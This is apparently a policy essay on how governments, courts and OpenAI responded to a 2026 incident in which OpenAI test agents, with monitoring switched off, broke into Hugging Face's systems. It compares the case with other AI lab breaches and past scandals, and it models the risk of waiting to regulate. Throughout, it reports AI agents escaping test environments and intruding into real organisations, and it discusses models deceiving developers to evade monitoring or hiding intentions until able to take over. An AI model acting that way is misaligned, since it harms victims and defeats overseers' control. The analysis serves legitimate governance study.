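The promised changes address these failures fairly directly. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with access to tools that is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is isolating its test environments more strictly and writing clearer rules about who can stop an experiment and who can approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company also paused reinforcement learning on the models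 it was preparing for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI made these changes within about five weeks of its admission, much faster than any legislature could have acted. But it wrote the new rules itself and can relax them when a competitor pulls ahead. Outsiders also have limited means of checking them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, later complained that even the independent investigators had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack.

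### The Medicare breach and other incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach looks less impressive compared with its handling of an incident in Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tighter controls on AI.

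OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face breach within two days of tracing it, when Hugging Face had already disclosed it and was looking for the culprit. But the Australian government, which did not know to look for a breach, was not told about the Medicare one for about three months. OpenAI may not have known about that breach for part of that time. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that many incidents may never become public.

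Other companies had similar accidents. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. On 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a hacking test, after guessing passwords that it treated as part of the exercise. These reports made it harder to blame the Hugging Face breach on one careless company. They also helped OpenAI by letting it describe the problem as industry-wide.

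### Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the first bill two days after OpenAI's admission. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the largest AI companies to slow or shut down a model the department considered too dangerous. Such a power would likely take more than two days to design, so the sponsors had probably prepared the bill earlier and used the breach as a policy window, much as Kingdon's theory would predict.

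On 3 September Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the House. The bill would give the government's standards agency a year to write standards for using AI agents securely, according to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026). Organisations would keep an inventory of their agents, as well as logs that nobody could secretly alter. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them.

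The Stop Rogue AI Act addresses little of what caused the breach. It covers organisations that deploy agents on their own networks, whereas the Hugging Face breach began in a developer's research programme. An inventory of agents might have helped Hugging Face work out which ones were its own, but it would not have made OpenAI switch on its monitoring. Several technology companies support the bill, though such support is easier to win for voluntary standards.

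Hawley opened an inquiry with a 9 September letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that Hawley called the company's conduct "reckless" and asked it to provide, by 1 October, internal communications and the reasons for its leaders' decisions. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, separately asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models. In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

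This burst of activity came seven weeks after OpenAI's admission, and the breach was only one reason for it. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) links it partly to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI and who said both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. The article also notes that Congress has long let technology bills die, including narrow ones with support from both parties.

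Altman declined to attend a Senate hearing on 30 September, according to Hawley, who chaired it. Hawley argued for a simple liability rule, "if you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, the law professor who compared the reports on the breach to a criminal indictment, wanted Congress to consider strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not careless. But he proposed it for agents that cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face breach probably caused none of these, so such a law would warn companies about future incidents without remedying this one.

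### The argument about China

The senators disagreed about whether stricter rules would let China get ahead. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, described lawmakers as "between a rock and a hard place", since limits on American companies could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not adopt them. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but opposed a halt, saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet and social media, would let AI agents operate unchecked in its economy.

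Ernst's argument is reasonable against a general pause, which would put the United States at a serious disadvantage if China carried on, but it is weaker against rules for containing dangerous tests. Such rules would cause some expense and delay, since OpenAI says its own fixes caused significant amounts of both. But a company also loses time when its models break into other businesses, as OpenAI did when it had to stop training and investigate. An American rule requiring a containment plan before a hacking test would add little to what China's ethics reviews already require on paper.

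Gallego's argument also has limits. The Chinese government may well restrict agents that threaten public order at home while tolerating risky research inside its companies, especially if it promises an advantage over the United States. Neither side at the hearing offered much evidence of what China would do.

### Lawsuits under older laws

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in a California court. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the suit's central claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". LASST asked the court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. It did not ask for damages.

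The claim rests on California's hacking law, which applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to. OpenAI could answer that its agents acted on their own. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST hopes to defeat this argument with a California law in force since 1 January 2026. Under that law, a defendant who developed or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

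That rule removes one defence, but LASST must still show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Prosecutors face the same difficulty under the federal hacking law. The rule also refers to harm to the plaintiff, but the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST. OpenAI has called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a more threatening case against OpenAI on 16 November, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported. Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI knowingly tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". The allegation concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, so the state may not need to show that anyone at the company knew of the break-in. OpenAI admits in its own report that the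 monitoring was off, which supports part of the allegation.

According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta counted the breach among "80 known incidents", and OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" faces. A court could reasonably answer that this does not excuse OpenAI. If the state wins, other companies will have a strong reason to monitor their tests, but they may also become more reluctant to publish reports as frank as OpenAI's.

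The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

### Europe and the research exemption

The European Union had a law on powerful AI models before the breach, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's admission. Europe's first reaction was still slow. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that a group representing small technology companies described the response at the end of July as "silence". The Commission's AI Office had 145 staff at the time, 38 of them on its safety team.

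The Commission's first formal step was to write to more than 30 companies around the world, as *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August. By mid-October it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about their breaches, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

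On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that these could open that month or slip to January. Officially, the Commission had only asked for information and was still reading the replies.

Any investigation will have to deal with Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on models before a company puts them on the market or into service. The lawyer Barry Scannell told Euronews that the Act therefore "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from a test. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped model as one a company had put into service.

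The Commission's position has shifted. In September it told Tech Policy Press that developers must manage severe risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its first large training run. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports both this statement and the Commission's admission that OpenAI had failed to file a report, required under the Act, on an incident in May when its models had also escaped from testing. The Act could require that report only if it can apply to incidents during tests. In October, an unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but that it could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in Europe, so the official thought the Act covered its case.

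Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has argued that the Act can apply when a company uses a model only internally, which could cover a model that helps its engineers with their daily work. This argument is less useful here because Apollo accepts that experiments before any such use fall outside the Act.

The Commission's best case probably concerns GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model was already on sale in Europe when the tests were run, OpenAI could not easily call them pre-release testing. The Commission has a weaker case on the research model, which did most of the damage, because OpenAI never planned to sell it. Scannell's reading fits the text better for that model, although it oddly gives a company fewer duties for the more dangerous of two models.

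Even if the Commission's October position prevails, it would let the Commission act only after a model had escaped. The Commission could punish a developer for a badly contained test but could not inspect the test beforehand. Its power to order a model off the market is also of little use if the model was never on the market, and OpenAI had already deactivated its research model by late July.

### What was binding by December 2026

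The breach led to no new binding rules except those OpenAI imposed on itself. The other measures were either proposals or laws that predated the breach.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it cover internal tests? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's new controls | In use, but voluntary | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Binding, passed before the breach | Disputed |
| FTC demands for documents | Formal legal demands, investigation under way | They ask about past incidents but set no rule |
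| LASST and California lawsuits | Pending, under older laws | Possibly, depending on what the courts order |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Proposal | Perhaps, if officials judged the model too dangerous |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposal | Mostly not |
| Sanders's bill | Proposal | Yes, by pausing advanced development |
| Australia's tighter controls | Planned | Unclear |

Any bill that the U.S. Congress does not pass before its session ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

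### Comparison with 2018

The two cases differ most in who was to blame and in how the authorities treated them.

| | Gene-edited babies, 2018 | OpenAI breach, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who found out | A reporter reading a trial registry | The victim's security team |
| Time to disclosure | About a month after the twins' birth | 7 days from the start of the intrusion; 12 until OpenAI was named |
| Breach of a prior rule | Yes, of ministry rules with weak penalties | Alleged under California law, disputed under EU law |
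| Identifiable victims | Three children and their parents | Hugging Face and a few account holders on other services |
| Individual blame | He Jiankui and two colleagues convicted | None; the lawsuits target the company |
| Speed of official action | Order to stop within days | After OpenAI's admission: first bill in 2 days, Senate inquiry in 7 weeks, state lawsuit in 17 weeks |
| New law | A specific crime after 25 months | None after four and a half months |

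The last row makes China's response look better than it should. Four and a half months after the news about He Jiankui broke, China had published draft rules but had not created a new crime either, so it is too early to say that the OpenAI breach has led to nothing. The more revealing difference is that Chinese officials halted He Jiankui's work within days, while OpenAI decided for itself which experiments to pause and when to resume them.

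The two cases are worth comparing. In both, researchers did something dangerous where the law had a gap. China had banned implanting edited embryos but had not made it a crime, and the EU had regulated powerful models but exempted research. Some people saw warning signs in both cases, but nobody who understood them used the power to stop the work. The ethics committee in Shenzhen and the monitoring system at OpenAI should also have caught the problems.

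The first argument against comparing the breach to He Jiankui's gene editing is that he planned the births and hid them from the authorities, while nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. China could also deal with much of the public anger by jailing him, but no single person at OpenAI is an obvious equivalent. Finally, the children will carry their edited genes for life, whereas Hugging Face rebuilt its servers and replaced its passwords.

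Governments could forbid what He Jiankui did and lose almost nothing, but AI companies need to run hacking tests. His experiment was also the only known case of its kind. Several AI companies reported breaches within months of each other, so punishing the worst offender would not fix the practices it shares with its competitors.

The Hugging Face breach resembles Jesse Gelsinger's death in 1999 more than it resembles the case of the gene-edited babies. Both happened during legitimate safety tests after the teams had mishandled earlier warning signs. Other gene therapy teams admitted problems of their own after Gelsinger's death, as other AI companies did after the breach. But the FDA had the power to halt the university's trials, and it did so four months after he died. Four months after the breach, California had only just filed its lawsuit, and no American agency had clear authority to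 halt a company's internal tests.

### The conditions for lasting reform

The breach clearly meets only one of the five conditions that seem to favour an international agreement after a disaster: it had a clear cause. OpenAI's report explains which safeguard was off and where the warnings got lost. Researchers understand less well why the models behaved as they did, but regulators don't need to know that to require monitoring.

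Two more conditions were partly met. The harm crossed borders, since Hugging Face has European customers and the Medicare portal was Australian, but it was small. Some solutions were ready, as the first bill showed, and OpenAI understood the technical fixes for its test environment well enough to start on them within weeks. But nobody had a finished legal text on how to run dangerous AI tests.

The other two conditions are missing. AI has no international body like the IAEA that could draft a treaty, and governments disagree about how to regulate it. At a G20 meeting in early September, American officials pressed other countries to take a hands-off approach, while the Commission insisted that its existing law was enough. The situation looks most like the aftermath of Three Mile Island, which led to voluntary measures and no treaty, and OpenAI's new controls fit that pattern.

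The comparison with Three Mile Island may be too pessimistic, because that was a single accident and the AI companies have had many. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the senators that the recent incidents were "our warning shots". If incidents continue at this rate, legislators will have more occasions to act than they had after 1979, and companies will find it harder to call each new breach unprecedented.

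## Whether it is safe to wait for an incident

Governments that see the breaches of 2026 as warning shots still have to decide whether to write strict rules now or wait for clearer evidence. There are good arguments for waiting, but waiting is a bet that the next few incidents will be small enough to learn from.

### The case for waiting

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can change its course fairly easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, companies have invested in the technology and customers depend on it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that control has by then "become costly and slow".

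In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei uses the first half of the dilemma to explain why Anthropic did not press for stronger laws earlier. He writes that by 2023 the company could see that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons or might escape human control, but it was less clear how these dangers would appear or how to test for them. A law written then could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the main risks.

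Amodei warns that if a company fixes a list of requirements in advance, those that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. Anthropic has had this problem several times with its own voluntary safety framework. A company can rewrite its framework when it notices the problem, but a legislature may take years to amend a law. Existing laws have similar gaps. New York's compute threshold misses most of the Claude models released in 2026, and the European Union exempted pre-market testing, the stage at which the Hugging Face breach began.

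Waiting also gives legislators better evidence. Before July 2026, few would have thought to specify who may restart a hacking test after a fault. OpenAI's report on the breach made the need for such a rule obvious.

Another argument for waiting is that rules have more legitimacy after a visible disaster, because legislators can more easily explain what a rule is for. Strict rules impose burdens on people who doubt the danger, some of whom may be right. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei blames sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 for a backlash that polarised the subject. Frazier (2026), writing for the legal publication Lawfare, thought the essay's principles could lead to a more "evidence-driven approach".

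These arguments are weaker than they look. Collingridge did not recommend waiting. According to Genus and Stirling, he advised governments to keep their options open, move in small steps and prefer decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply. A duty to monitor dangerous AI tests meets that standard fairly well, because companies could stop monitoring at once if it proved useless. Collingridge also warned that competitors tend to concentrate on improving the same technology and lose interest in alternatives, which makes it harder to change course later.

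Legislators may not need to foresee everything a technology will do, either. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, examines about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Regulators coped well with new technologies when the harm had a familiar cause, such as a known pollutant. They struggled when the mechanism was new, as with CFCs' damage to the ozone layer. Breaking into someone else's computers is a familiar harm with familiar defences, such as isolation, monitoring and secure logs, so legislators could require those defences now. They would find it harder to write a good rule about AI systems that deceive their developers, so the case for waiting is stronger there.

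A visible incident does not settle the question of legitimacy either. About a month after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving licence offices notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

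### How much evidence is enough

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that much stronger government action should wait for "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today", and for enough knowledge of the danger to write rules that might work. Until then he favoured limited rules, such as requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response on the forum LessWrong, objected that the essay accepted that AI might kill everyone but warned against proposing anything too burdensome.

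By June, Amodei thought there was enough evidence for binding rules. "Now the risks are clearly here," he wrote, pointing mainly to the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, his own company's model. He proposed that outside testers check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block the release of a model that failed. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. But he advised against writing rules for even worse dangers until they were closer.

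In September he went further and called for slower progress in AI capabilities, partly because of the Hugging Face breach. He still opposes an American pause that China does not join. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that on 6 December he called the chances of China joining a global pause "very low", adding, "but we should try". He thinks such a pause could give researchers at least another year or two to work on safety.

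Amodei came to favour binding rules a month before the breach, when no AI disaster had occurred, because of what a model could do. A government that wants evidence before it acts therefore does not need an incident to get it, which removes much of the reason to wait for one.

But his condition is so loose that people who dislike regulation can always say the evidence is not yet strong enough. It also leaves out the time it takes to pass a law. Amodei himself writes that Congress can take several years to act, and he worried in June that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology. A government that starts drafting only when the evidence is convincing will have no rule in force for some time afterwards.

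### Why people may misread a warning

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that a disaster serves as a warning only if people understand beforehand what such an event would mean and what they should do about it. Otherwise they may blame something else or get used to it. Suppose an AI system that ran intensive-care equipment killed patients in several hospitals. One hospital might report a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the common cause, much of the public would have lost interest.

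*Will there be warning shots?*, part of an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the real example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Biosecurity experts were worried about this research before the COVID-19 pandemic, and experts still disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak. Despite that possibility, the riskiest experiments were continuing largely unrestricted around the world in August 2025. The supplement suggests that the pandemic may have made reform harder by politicising the issue.

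The United States had paused funding for some of this research in 2014 because experts were worried about it, and lifted the pause in 2017. It did not suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research more broadly until May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began. Experts' forecasts were therefore enough to produce a narrow, temporary limit, but a wider one took years even after a disaster that killed millions.

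A disaster can also strengthen the case for developing AI faster. The supplement suggests that if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might reply that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against the next attack. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States spent heavily to catch up. Senators who worry about China could react similarly to an AI incident.

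The July breach partly eases the worry about misreading. OpenAI identified which safeguards had failed, and the first bill in Congress came within days. Axios reported that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". But the breach was unusually easy to understand because both companies had made it public. The Medicare breach, by contrast, did not become public for about three months.

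The risk of misreading is mainly a reason to prepare. A government could teach its officials what to look for, draft a bill and still wait for an incident before passing it. That approach would be much safer than waiting unprepared, but it would not help if the first serious incident were too large to recover from.

### An incident with no second chance

Politicians could wait until after most past disasters to act, because societies survived them and could then make reforms. Even after Chernobyl, governments were able to negotiate two conventions. Some people who fear human extinction argue that AI is different because a single incident could kill everyone, and a smaller one might not come first.

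This argument also gives some reason for hope, because politicians would die along with everyone else. Those who understood the danger might treat it like the threat of war and act before a disaster. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had exploded one. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because the American government responded to the danger of a German bomb by building its own.

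Yudkowsky and Soares add in their supplement that an AI system capable of taking over would not make clumsy attempts that people could stop. Any disaster that people survived would therefore probably involve a weaker system, and companies could blame its weakness or the person who misused it. Legislators might then fix the weaker system's faults without addressing the larger danger.

The best reply is that AI systems are good at some things and bad at others. A model might be excellent at hacking but poor at judging whether its plan will succeed, so failed attempts could well come before a successful one. Developers also replace their models often, so a model with its own aims might act too early because it expected to be retrained. The July breach fits with uneven ability, since the agents broke into another company to find answers that most of them already had.

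This makes some warning likely but not certain, and it is unclear how much developers would learn from it. In 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a rehearsal for the Apollo 1 mission. *Will there be warning shots?* points out that NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause, and six of the seven missions they later sent to land on the moon succeeded. AI developers train their models instead of designing each part, so they often cannot explain a failure in the same way. Developers can therefore learn to contain models better after an incident like the July breach without learning how to build safer ones.

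### Germline editing and AI compared

China made it a crime to implant edited embryos only after a scandal, and the delay did limited damage. Whether the same approach would be safe for AI depends mostly on six differences between AI and embryo editing.

| | Germline editing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single event | Harm to the children from one project | Damage across the internet or, in the worst case, a permanent loss of human control |
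| Reversibility | Permanent for the child, but confined to a few families for decades | Easy if the developer can shut the model down, perhaps impossible if the model has spread |
| Visibility | A birth, and a DNA test that can reveal the edit years later | Often hidden inside a company or its victim's computers |
| Number of actors | Many fertility clinics could try, but few scientists have | A handful of companies, each running thousands of agents |
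| Commercial pressure | Very little before 2025 | Very strong |
| Pace of change | Still unsafe 14 years after biologists adapted CRISPR | Major new models within months |

The first two rows matter most because they determine whether anyone can learn from the worst event. Incident-triggered governance has worked very well in aviation. Investigators study every crash in detail, and the FAA keeps fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. But even the worst crash leaves people alive to improve the next aircraft. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. It counts this as a success only if the environment does not collapse suddenly or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime.

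Germline editing would also leave plenty of time to pass a law after a first incident. A badly edited child may suffer for life, which is a serious wrong, but the edit could reach a large share of humanity only over many generations. The most serious AI risks might leave no time to pass a law after the first incident.

Only the small number of actors may make AI easier to control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies have responded fairly well to extreme risks from scientific research, such as those from early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The researchers formed small, closely connected groups, so they could debate the danger among themselves, and many depended on public money, so funders could stop the work. Only a few companies work at the frontier of AI, but they pay for their own research, so governments cannot stop them by withholding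 grants.

The same article puts artificial intelligence as a whole among the hardest technologies to control. The term covers so many activities that a rule is likely to restrict harmless ones and miss dangerous ones. Legislators can reduce this problem by regulating specific experiments at frontier companies, just as they banned implanting edited embryos without banning genetics.

Commercial pressure and the pace of change make waiting more dangerous. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. A long legal delay matters more in AI because several new models may appear before a rule takes effect. Legislators may then be regulating systems much more powerful than the one involved in the incident.

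### What a delay could cost

A simple calculation can illustrate how these differences affect the risk of waiting. All its inputs except the length of the delay are invented, so it is not a forecast.

Suppose the severity of AI incidents follows a power law, as the severity of earthquakes roughly does, so most incidents are small and a few are enormous. Let severity 1 be the smallest incident that makes society react, and let catastrophe begin at severity 1,000. If a severity 1 incident caused $100 million of damage, a catastrophe would cause at least $100 billion.

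Under a power law, the share of noticed incidents that reach severity *s* or more is (1/*s*)^*a*. The exponent *a* determines how quickly incidents become rarer as they get worse. If *a* is 1, incidents at least ten times as severe are ten times as rare. If *a* is 0.5, severity has to rise a hundredfold before incidents become ten times as rare, so very large ones are much more common. The chance that any one noticed incident is catastrophic, *p*, is therefore:

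- for *a* = 1: (1/1,000)^1 = 0.001, or 0.1%
- for *a* = 0.5: (1/1,000)^0.5 ≈ 0.032, or 3.2%

Suppose four noticed incidents happen each year. The first prompts legislators to start work, and their rule takes effect 27 months later, the same delay as before China's criminal ban. Another nine incidents happen in the meantime (4 per year × 2.25 years).

The chance that one incident stops short of catastrophe is 1 − *p*. If the incidents are independent, the chance that all nine do so is (1 − *p*)^9. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one catastrophe before the rule takes effect:

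- for *a* = 1: 1 − 0.999^9 ≈ 0.9%
- for *a* = 0.5: 1 − 0.968^9 ≈ 25%

The first incident could also be catastrophic. Including it raises the results to about 1% and 27%.

Shortening the delay reduces the risk almost proportionally, and a rising rate of incidents increases it. In the last three rows below, the rate starts at four incidents a year and doubles every year.

| Delay and rate | Further incidents | Chance of catastrophe, *a* = 1 | Chance of catastrophe, *a* = 0.5 |
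|---|---|---|---|
| 27 months, steady rate | 9 | 0.9% | 25% |
| 12 months, steady rate | 4 | 0.4% | 12% |
| 6 months, steady rate | 2 | 0.2% | 6% |
| 27 months, doubling rate | About 22 | 2% | 50% |
| 12 months, doubling rate | About 6 | 0.6% | 17% |
| 6 months, doubling rate | About 2 | 0.2% | 7% |

Acting quickly matters more when incidents are becoming more frequent, because most of them happen late in the delay. If their rate keeps doubling, a government that acts after six months avoids about 20 of the 22 incidents.

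The exponent *a* matters even more than the delay. At a steady rate, changing *a* from 1 to 0.5 makes a catastrophe about 28 times as likely, while cutting the delay from 27 months to six makes it about a quarter as likely. Too few serious AI incidents have occurred to estimate *a* with any confidence, so a government that waits accepts a risk that might be under 1% or might be 25%.

For germline editing, the same calculation would give a chance of almost zero, because the severity of an incident was limited. He Jiankui's experiment produced three edited children. A catastrophe a thousand times as large would have meant 3,000, and no clinic could plausibly have created that many before the law changed.

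The calculation assumes that incidents do not become more severe over time, but Amodei expects them to. In September, he warned that within six to twelve months, a group of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's but were more capable might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. If all nine incidents in the first example were ten times as severe, any that would have reached severity 100 would reach 1,000, and the chance of a catastrophe would rise to about 9% for *a* = 1 and 61% for *a* = 0.5.

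The delay could also be longer than 27 months. Governments usually act only after several focusing events, so the first noticed incident may not start the legislative process. The rule might also fail once in force. If a dangerous AI system hid its intentions until it was strong enough to succeed, small incidents would be weak evidence of how likely a large one was.

Other omissions make the risk look too high. Companies can act much faster than legislators, as OpenAI did when it tightened its controls within weeks. Regulators can sometimes use existing laws, and potential victims can improve their defences. All of these responses could reduce the number of incidents before a new rule takes effect.

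The calculation also leaves out the drawbacks of acting early. Strict rules can delay useful products, and Amodei believes AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But the drawbacks depend on the rule. If a catastrophe means at least $100 billion in damage, even a 0.9% chance of one means an expected loss of at least $900 million. A monitoring rule that prevented half of such catastrophes would be worth at least $450 million over the 27 months, and it would probably cost the few companies at the frontier less than that. A general pause would cost far more, so governments would need stronger evidence to justify one.

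## Rules written in advance and triggered by incidents

Governments can take a middle course between imposing a general pause and waiting for a disaster. They can decide now which events count as warnings, who judges them and what must follow, so that a small incident brings a fast response. The main tool is a pre-set trigger, a condition that legislators write into a rule and that starts a defined response when it is met. Most of the political argument then happens before the incident. Afterwards, officials only have to decide whether the condition was met, though companies may still dispute that.

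### Two precedents for acting before harm

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was working with a virus known to cause tumours, and colleagues feared that altered microbes might cause cancer or resist antibiotics. Scientists halted this research more or less worldwide, as Schweikart (2019) recounts in *What Is Prudent Governance of Human Genome Editing?* In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume it, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then based its official guidelines on these precautions.

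The halt was possible because there were few researchers, they relied mostly on public grants, and nobody yet had a product to sell. The guidelines were also easy to relax, and the NIH relaxed them as experiments showed little danger.

Some critics call Asilomar an overreaction because the feared harms never appeared. Schweikart replies that nobody knew this in 1975. That reply seems right, because a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be small. Others object that nearly everyone there was a scientist in the field, so the meeting dealt with laboratory safety and neglected ethics and politics. Berg and a fellow organiser, Maxine Singer, later answered that time was short and public health was more urgent. The NIH could also enforce its guidelines only on researchers who wanted its funding.

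Britain's embryo regulator has power over privately funded work too. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in 1978, the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In 1984 the committee recommended a licensing authority and a limit of 14 days on growing embryos in the laboratory. Parliament adopted both in the 1990 law on fertility treatment, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began work in 1991. It inspects clinics and laboratories and can refuse or withdraw a licence. The authority already existed when CRISPR arrived, and in 2016 it licensed Kathy Niakan to edit embryos for research, on condition that nobody transferred them to a woman.

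Researchers accepted this system partly because they feared a ban. In 1985 a bill to ban embryo research won a large majority in an early vote in the House of Commons. A clear limit and a public regulator reassured enough politicians to save the research. AI companies might accept similar regulation if a bill to pause their work came close to passing.

Opponents of embryo research say that licensing makes it respectable. Clinics have complained about paperwork and fees, and some scientists want to study embryos beyond 14 days, which only Parliament can allow. Britain also took 12 years after the first IVF birth to pass a law, which was fast enough for embryo research but would be too slow for AI.

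### What companies must report

A rule triggered by an incident can work only if someone outside the company learns of the incident. Three American states and the European Union already require developers to report some incidents.

| Rules | Deadline | Near misses | Internal research |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Only some cases of deception by a model | Yes, if the incident qualifies |
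| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Same as California | Yes, if the incident qualifies |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Probably the same | Probably the same |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for severe damage to critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, other limits for other harms | Mostly not | Disputed |

The three states also set a 24-hour limit when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives the Illinois deadlines, and Zhang, Kodama and colleagues' *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026) gives the European ones. The European code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show that they meet the AI Act's requirements in some other way.

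The deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
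- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

Under these definitions, OpenAI may not have had to report the July 2026 breach to California, although the law had been in force for six months. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The state would have had to argue that the agents deceived OpenAI, not just that they escaped its controls. It would also have had to show that the models exceeded the law's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, because below that threshold the law only encourages companies to report.

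An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act would have covered near misses. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that it counted as incidents events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request. The list also included escaped weights and critical failures of technical controls, according to the National Law Review. An agent that broke out of its test environment would probably have qualified. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's four categories instead.

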